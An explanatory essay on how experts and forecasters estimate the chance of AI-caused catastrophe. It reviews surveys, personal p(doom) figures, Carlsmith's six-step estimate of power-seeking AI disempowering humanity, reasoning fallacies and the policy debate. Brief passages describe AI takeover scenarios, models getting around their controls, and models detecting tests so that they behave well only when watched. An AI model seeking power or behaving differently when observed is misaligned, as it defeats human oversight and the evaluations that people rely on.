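The ranking differs slightly from LEAP's, partly because the categories differ. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and misaligned systems. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns, "weapons and cyberattacks" came first, but only 27% chose it.

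### Why this is not a 10% chance of a million deaths

A risk would reach the catastrophic level if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. There were ten areas of harm in all, including privacy and environmental damage. The experts gave one probability for the whole level, without separating deaths from financial losses.

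The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is therefore an upper limit on the average probability these experts gave to a million deaths from that risk. Their actual figure might have been 15% or 1%, and we can't tell which from the study. An expert could easily have given concentration of power or environmental harm a high rating without expecting many deaths.

The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 shows that an event can meet the financial criterion while falling far short of the one for deaths. The Japanese government has put its cost at around $200 billion, twice the financial threshold, but the death toll was in the low thousands, even including deaths from the evacuation. Ordinary crime could also come close to the financial threshold. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which would add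 up to about $105 billion over five years at that rate. AI is responsible for only some of those losses, but an expert who expected AI fraud to grow quickly and counted accumulated losses could have predicted a "catastrophe" with no deaths.

Press reports often mentioned only deaths, although meeting any one of the study's three criteria counted as catastrophic harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with one-in-five odds that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions", and gave the full definition only further down. The opening also misdescribed the 21.5%, which was the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, not of AI acquiring them. AInauten's summary, under the same headline, changed "could kill millions" to "killing millions". Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, had included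 all three criteria in a statement that appears in *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*.

The experts never estimated the combined chance of the 18 risks, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against calculating one from the separate figures, because the categories overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if all 18 would happen together or not at all.

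Another difference is that the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians, so the Delphi figures could be higher even if both groups gave the same answers to the same questions. For example, if nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 10%.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part debated in teams and were paid partly for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the AI experts gave a median 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2.13%. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people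 left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

Saeri and colleagues attribute the 3% forecast to the tournament's participants in general, but it came only from the AI experts. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, higher than their estimate for AI. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, which fits RAND's finding that nuclear weapons would leave many survivors.

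Both superforecasters and experts gave higher estimates when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So the groups disagreed partly about whether such AI was coming, but mostly about what would happen if it did.

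Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views for a longer exchange. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Again, neither side changed its views much. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought serious harm was possible but a long way off.

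AI has progressed faster since 2022 than either group expected. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups' estimates of catastrophe assumed slower progress than has occurred, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

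In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked people who publish AI research how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. Disempowerment could leave everyone alive, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of mass death.

Answers to the group's 2022 survey depended heavily on how the question was worded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of such an outcome from advances in AI, but 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI systems. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Naming a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

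### Personal estimates

People in the AI industry often give a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They usually don't specify a date, and by "doom" they may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is unusually clear because it specifies the death of all humans within a decade. Nolan reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, said more senior employees at AI developers were more worried.

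Most other prominent estimates are vaguer. Scribner reports that Dario Amodei has given a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk about 20%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20%, but calls all such numbers a wild guess. In 2024 he put it above 50% on his own judgement alone, but lowered it to account for other people's views. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, has said 99.99%.

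Sceptics can be just as confident. In 2024 Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, put the chance below 0.01%, lower than that of an asteroid wiping us out. In September 2026 he said any figure was a wild guess, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The investor Marc Andreessen has put the chance at zero. The software engineer Grady Booch compared it to the chance of all the oxygen in a room moving into one corner.

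One person's estimate can vary greatly with the definition of catastrophe. In 2023 Paul Christiano, later head of safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute, gave a nearly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that most people would die in that time. In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance of "doom" anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on what the word meant. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at 50% that month, assuming someone builds superintelligence.

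### Which figures can be compared

| Who | Event and threshold | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe, over 10% of people die in five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people die in five years, any cause | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 15% |
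| LEAP experts, superforecasters, public, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62%, 70%, 35% |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters, 2026 | The same (calculated) | 2031 | None | About 16%, 18% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | No new safeguards, one risk at a time | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people in five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.35%, 5%, 12% |
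| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | None | 5% |
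| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | About 2036 | None | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | A catastrophic outcome | No date | None | 10–25% |
| Irving, 2026 | "Doom" | No date | Superintelligence exists | 50% |
| LeCun, 2024 | "Doom" | No date | None | Below 0.01% |

The 2022 tournament and the LEAP survey are the most comparable of these studies because they use the same threshold and have three dates in common. The 2022 AI experts gave figures similar to those LEAP's experts gave for a scenario of rapid progress. But the 2022 experts didn't have to assume rapid progress, and the two projects recruited different kinds of expert, so the similar figures don't show that opinion has stayed the same.

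Some of the other estimates limit one another. Extinction within five years would also be a global catastrophe, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance must give at least a 10% chance to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Every global catastrophe would also pass the threshold of 50 deaths. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of passing that threshold by 2050 and at most a 5% chance of a global catastrophe, which suggests that they expect fewer than one in ten of the futures with a serious AI disaster to include a global one.

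The Delphi percentages aren't comparable with either set, because financial losses alone could meet their definition. The survey of AI researchers and most personal estimates include outcomes that people would survive. The forecasts of about 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic cover only 2028 and use a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

Estimates differ widely even when the questions are clear. In the rapid scenario, LEAP's median forecasts imply about a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2036. Hubinger considers the death of everyone at least five times as likely as that.

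## Why these outcomes are hard to imagine and to assess

Hubinger gave that estimate in support of Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Forlini reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that the post had over 150 million views within two days.

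The post didn't explain how everyone would die. It came closest in a passage, quoted by PBS, that predicts AI that can break into any computer, transform any field overnight and gain "real power and resources", but none of these abilities kills anyone by itself. Coxon has said that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", though he discussed ways AI could wipe out humanity in a long interview with the broadcaster Megyn Kelly, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).

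### Does a warning need a story?

Forlini called the post vague and complained that it named no project that companies could cancel. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had exposed no wrongdoing at either company. Gizmodo noted that Coxon acknowledged he was revealing no secrets.

The critics are right about one part of Coxon's post, the claim that neither company was acting responsibly. That claim is about present conduct and needs evidence. But in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

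The warning about extinction is a forecast, so no leaked email could prove it. It was also less vague than it first appeared. NDTV quotes Coxon raising the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, and Hubinger clarifying that present models pose a low risk and that the worry is superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Newport, who found the whole warning outrageous, narrowed it further to a single kind of agent.

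A warning can be sound even if it doesn't specify how the harm would happen. An engineer can warn that a bridge is overloaded without knowing which bolt will fail. But the engineer has calculations and records of other bridges that collapsed, and a warning about AI needs some comparable support. People also need to know where they could intervene to prevent the harm. A general fear of superintelligence might justify slowing AI development, but it doesn't tell a hospital or a water company what to prepare for.

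Coxon's sincerity is a separate matter from whether he is right. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he gains nothing if the warning makes the company look more valuable, but he still owns shares in OpenAI.

The size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence either. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares his post with Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about a million. Between Sharma's post and Coxon's, most Americans had turned against new data centres, so more people were ready to listen. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep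 hearing it. This can happen just as easily whether or not the belief is true.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with chess is a defence of predicting the result without describing the moves, and chess ratings make it precise. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the stronger player's expected score is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the difference between the players' ratings. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing which opening the players will choose.

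On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares treated how an AI would kill people as a separate question from why it would. He said that very smart systems with strange drives would rearrange the world for their own purposes, "and we die as a side effect". He conceded that this might be too abstract.

The usual objection is that nobody can test the claim that a superintelligence could kill everyone if the method is left open. If someone shows that one weapon couldn't do it, a believer can always reply that a superintelligence would find another. Chess players have good reason to be confident about who will win, because ratings summarise thousands of finished games and every new game could prove a forecast wrong. There is no similar record of conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and if humanity lost one, there might be nobody left to record the result.

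But the argument's earlier premises can be tested. Researchers can measure whether AI is becoming more capable, whether training produces aims that nobody intended, and whether models get around their controls. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to all three. Repeated good results should count against the argument, but they are becoming harder to rely on. Coxon told Axios that models now routinely detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test might be doing so only because it is being tested.

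The chess comparison shows that people would probably lose to a far stronger opponent that wanted to beat them. Separate evidence is needed on whether anyone will build such an opponent and whether it would have that aim.

### How detail misleads

Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983. They asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake.

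This can't be right, since every flood that follows a Californian earthquake is also a flood in North America. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Experts also make this mistake, which Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In their research, professional forecasters judged a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union to be about three times as likely as the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

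Scenarios about AI can lead readers into the same mistake. *AI 2027* includes a named company, a committee vote and a date for the killing. A reader may find this more believable than the general claim that AI could kill most people in the 2030s, even though the general claim is at least as likely, because it includes that story and every other one with the same ending. Critics can make the reverse mistake of dismissing the danger because a detail of the story is wrong. The danger could still be real even if the committee never votes.

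Rewording a question can make the fallacy less common. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people committed it when asked how many people out of 100 fitted a description than when asked what percentage did. Asking forecasters how many of 1,000 possible futures include a disaster might help, although nobody can count futures the way they can count people.

### Multiplying the steps

Multiplying the chances of a story's steps is a good defence against the conjunction fallacy. If a story has six steps with a 50% chance each, the whole story has only a 1.6% chance, much lower than most people would guess.

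The method can also go badly wrong. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each, which gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. That alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because 2% events do happen. But a candidate popular enough to survive the first few stages would probably survive the later ones too, so 50% was too low for those.

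Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who list many stages often hesitate to give any of them a probability as high as 95%. They also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier stages have already happened when they estimate a later one. As a result, dividing almost any event into enough stages can make it look unlikely.

Suppose disaster requires six steps, and there is a 50% chance that AI will soon far surpass people. If it does, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. The chance of all six happening is then about 27%. Multiplying together the overall 50% chance of each step gives only 1.6%, because that calculation ignores that the same fact makes all six steps likely or unlikely together.

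A disaster is also more likely when several routes lead to it. If ten independent routes each had a 1.6% chance, at least one of them would happen about 15% of the time. The probability calculated for one route, if its numbers are right, is therefore a minimum for the disaster's overall probability.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It covers events before 2070, and he estimates the probability of each step assuming that all the previous steps have happened.

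| Step | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building very capable AI that can plan and understand its situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
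| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. In May 2022, a year after first sharing the report, Carlsmith added that the estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Neither figure is the chance of mass death, because the last two steps concern humanity's loss of power, and people could lose all their influence and stay alive. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt's figures suggest, a 5% chance of takeover would mean an expected death toll of about 2.5% of humanity, though Carlsmith and Greenblatt define the event differently. Carlsmith's calculation also leaves out terrorists, false alarms and every other danger that doesn't involve AI seeking power.

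Small changes to the estimates change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points makes the result 12%, and lowering each by ten points makes it 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of the third step is 30%, 40% or 50%.

Soares, who reviewed the report, objected that its format lowers the estimate. He gave the first step an 85% chance, the third and fifth 95% each, and treated the other three as practically certain, for a total of at least 77%. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave a total far below 0.001%. Splitting the question into steps didn't make the estimates agree, but it showed where people disagreed. Soares and Carlsmith differ by 55 percentage points on each of two steps: how hard it is to build safe systems, and whether a serious failure would grow into a complete loss of control.

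Both sides can learn from Silver's mistake. Someone who gets a very low overall probability should check whether one assumption would make several steps likely at once. Someone who assigns nearly every step a probability of 95% should ask what evidence could justify so much confidence about machines nobody has built.

### Counting past catastrophes

Forecasters often start with how often similar events have happened instead of using stories. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Steinhardt found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade, and 11 of those have happened since 1500.

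| Share of humanity killed | Number of people today | Yearly chance | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 8 million | 8% | About 88% |
| 1% | About 80 million | 2% | About 40% |
| 10% | About 800 million | 0.2% | About 5% |

The 10% row matches the usual size of a global catastrophe. Steinhardt estimated the yearly chance of one mostly from a pattern in the data, in which disasters ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. At 0.2% a year, the chance of at least one by 2100 would be about 14%. LEAP's experts seem to put the chance from causes other than AI much lower, at roughly 5%. They may be counting on better medicine and farming, or be too optimistic.

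The historical record is also uneven. The number of known catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records. Major famines and wars became much rarer after about 1960. Forecasters who start counting in 1500 will get a different answer from those who start in 1960, and they can't tell from history which period the next 25 years will resemble more.

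The pattern in Steinhardt's data can't extend to extinction. If it did, the yearly chance of extinction would be about one in 5,000, and our species would have had almost no chance of surviving for its roughly 300,000 years. But our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because anyone who looks back will find that their own species has survived, however dangerous the past was. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this.

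One way round the problem is to study other species, whose extinctions we can record. Fossils suggest that a typical species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's survival so far to estimate that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000. They also checked whether the result could be badly distorted because only survivors can make such an estimate, and found no sign of it.

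None of this measures the risk from AI, because there is no historical record of mass death caused by AI. Steinhardt argues that the past still helps us judge which new technologies to worry about. Most technologies have never caused a catastrophe of this size, so novelty alone is a poor reason for alarm. Death on a global scale has tended to come from vast natural events, self-replicating organisms, or organised groups seeking land or power. AI shares some of these traits, since it can copy itself and adapt quickly, and may be able to coordinate and seek power.

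AI's ability to copy itself is a reason to take it more seriously than most inventions, but it only loosely resembles a germ. Ordinary computer viruses also copy themselves, and none has killed anything like 1% of humanity. A copy of an AI model needs a powerful computer and electricity, whereas a germ can reproduce inside almost anybody.

### Numbers too large to feel

The "psychic numbing" that Slovic and Lin found in attitudes to nuclear strikes also affects answers to much less frightening questions. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked what people would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds were $80, $78 and $88. The respondents probably pictured one oily bird and offered money to relieve their distress about it.

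People also have trouble comparing a huge disaster with human extinction. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked in 2019 whether the bigger difference was between peace and a disaster that kills 80% of people, or between that disaster and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter chose the second. When the question described a very good long-term future for the survivors, more than three-quarters did, so most people evidently don't think about future generations until someone mentions them. Choosing the first difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since the first 80% of deaths outnumber the last 20% by four to one.

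People also struggle to estimate very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave human extinction this century a chance of a few per cent when answering in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of other rare events, the typical figure fell below one in a million. The form of the question changed the answer more than ten-thousandfold, which is a strong reason to distrust casual estimates of extinction.

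### The influence of films

Most people first came across the idea of deadly AI in a film. Coxon told CBS News that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from" *The Terminator*. The comparison gives people a familiar picture of machines escaping human control, but it also makes the warning easy to dismiss as science fiction.

Films can also direct attention to the wrong danger. They need heroes who can fight back, so they show armed robots more often than crop failures. A famine after a nuclear war would kill far more people than any plausible robot army in the next few years, but it would be hard to make into an action film, as would a disease that had spread everywhere before anyone noticed.

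A film sometimes makes these outcomes easier to imagine. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether anything like it could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The administration issued its first major directive on computer security the following year.

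The film was useful because Reagan asked someone to check it. We can't judge how probable a danger is from whether it has appeared in fiction. Film-makers imagined a worldwide pandemic before COVID-19, but they have also imagined many alien invasions, and none of those has happened.

### Joining stories to estimates

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining stories, which help people notice a danger, with numerical estimates, which help them decide how much to do about it. One team would regularly write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters. A separate team of insurance specialists would estimate the probability and damage of each, and decision-makers would then summarise the results. The teams would repeat the process, using what each had learned.

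Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An analyst who studies only the first group judges future dangers from past experience alone, which they call the Lucretius problem. The Fukushima nuclear plant had defences against waves of about 5.7 metres, partly because its designers relied on records of earlier tsunamis, but the wave that hit it in 2011 was about 14 metres high. Writing scenarios helps people imagine some of the disasters that nobody had thought of and start to assess them.

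The mathematical part starts from a standard insurance formula:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both N and the Zs are uncertain. As an invented example, if a type of epidemic has a 0.2% chance of occurring each year and would kill 5 million people on average, it causes 10,000 expected deaths a year. The calculation is simple, but it requires a description of the epidemic detailed enough to estimate its Z.

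American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers if a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium went off in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction. The insurers didn't have to estimate how likely such an attack was. They also know what the buildings in Atlanta are worth, while nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that escapes control.

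Keeping the writers apart from the people who set the probabilities is sensible, because a writer who has spent a month on a disaster will naturally find it believable. But the insurance team will still read a vivid story, so it could commit the conjunction fallacy too. The team could reduce this risk by estimating the probability of the general type of disaster before reading the detailed version. The method also can't show how many disasters remain unimagined, as Carpenter and colleagues accept. It is probably most useful for accidents, cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, where at least some of the steps resemble things that have already happened.

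### Mapping the pathways

Another approach is to map how harm could occur without putting a number on it. Chin does this with flow charts and describes each danger by features such as whether someone intended it, whether it came from an AI system's capabilities or its failure, and whether it follows a straight chain of events or involves feedback. These features suggest different safeguards. For example, checking customers' identities could stop a terrorist but would not prevent an accident.

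A scenario in which several smaller harms make one another worse is harder to show in a flow chart than one in which each step leads clearly to the next. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) divides the argument for such a scenario into three claims: that AI causes several kinds of harm, that the harms together do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total is large enough to be a catastrophe. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

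Bales compares this work to NASA looking for ways that a space mission could fail. NASA's engineers only need to find a failure plausible to plan for it, not prove that it will happen. Bales also states the model's assumptions, including that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. Readers who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence can therefore see that the model doesn't cover it.

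"Plausible enough to investigate" is a low standard, though. Bales deliberately leaves out ways that AI might help, such as by strengthening computer defences more than attacks. That is reasonable in a search for possible failures, but it means a reader can't derive a probability from the model. NASA also has test results for many of its parts, while nobody can yet test how a whole society responds to ten harms at once.

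### Finding where opponents part

Another method is to analyze the arguments of people who disagree. *Why They Disagree* used a group of language models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. About three-quarters of the arguments had unstated premises, which the models filled in.

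Optimists and pessimists about extinction from AI rarely disagree about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the probability of doom are almost as far apart as possible, agree about what AI can do now and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Learning more about today's models will therefore settle less of their disagreement than either might hope, unless it bears on one of those two questions.

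An argument's strength also depends on how its premises fit together. LeCun gives three separate arguments that the danger is manageable, so his conclusion could survive the failure of one. Yampolskiy's case that nobody can guarantee permanent control is a single argument whose premises work together. Pessimistic arguments also had slightly more premises on average (5.85) than optimistic ones (5.47). Multiplying the premises' probabilities, as Carlsmith does with his steps, would be wrong because some premises are extra evidence for a conclusion, not events that must all happen.

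The method can't show who is right. It relies on language models to guess what speakers left out, and podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts. But it takes much less effort than the Forecasting Research Institute's long discussions between sceptics and worried forecasters, and it points to a similar diagnosis. It would be most useful as preparation for the other methods. For example, if two people disagree mainly about whether people could recover from a failure, scenario writers should concentrate on what happens after the first failure.

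### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They compare three ways of forecasting. A car insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can combine observations with well-tested physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a tested theory, so they rely on personal judgement.

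Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to check against results. Suppose one forecaster gives 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance each, and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. Seeing no disasters would therefore favour the second forecaster only slightly, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much more ordinary probabilities, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to rare disasters.

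Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of fairness. They argue that a government shouldn't burden many people by restricting AI on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Another danger is that an enormous possible loss could justify almost any measure, even if the loss is very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and someone could invent endless threats with similar odds.

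Defenders of the estimates reply that a government can't avoid judging the risk, because letting companies carry on means acting as if the risk were acceptable. The writer Scott Alexander argued in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a number expresses a belief more clearly than a word like "unlikely", which one person may use for 30% and another for 1%. A weak basis for an estimate also doesn't make the risk low. If a figure of 10% is unreliable, the right figure could be 0.1% or 40%.

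Governments do act on the risk of events that have never happened. Engineers estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown before any commercial reactor had melted down. But they could add up the failure rates of pumps and valves they had tested, so their method was closer to the astronomer's than to a guess about superintelligence. Researchers can now measure some parts of the AI problem too, such as how often an agent evades its limits or how long a company takes to notice. These measurements should carry more weight than a personal p(doom).

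Both sides have a point, and how much the dispute matters depends on the policy. If a measure cut the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people by a tenth, it would save 80,000 lives on average if that chance were 0.1%, and 8 million if it were 10%. Better disease detection or a rule that companies must report serious incidents could be worth having in either case. A long halt to AI development would also delay new medicines and other benefits, so the case for it could be overwhelming at 10% and weak at 0.1%. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to tell those two apart.
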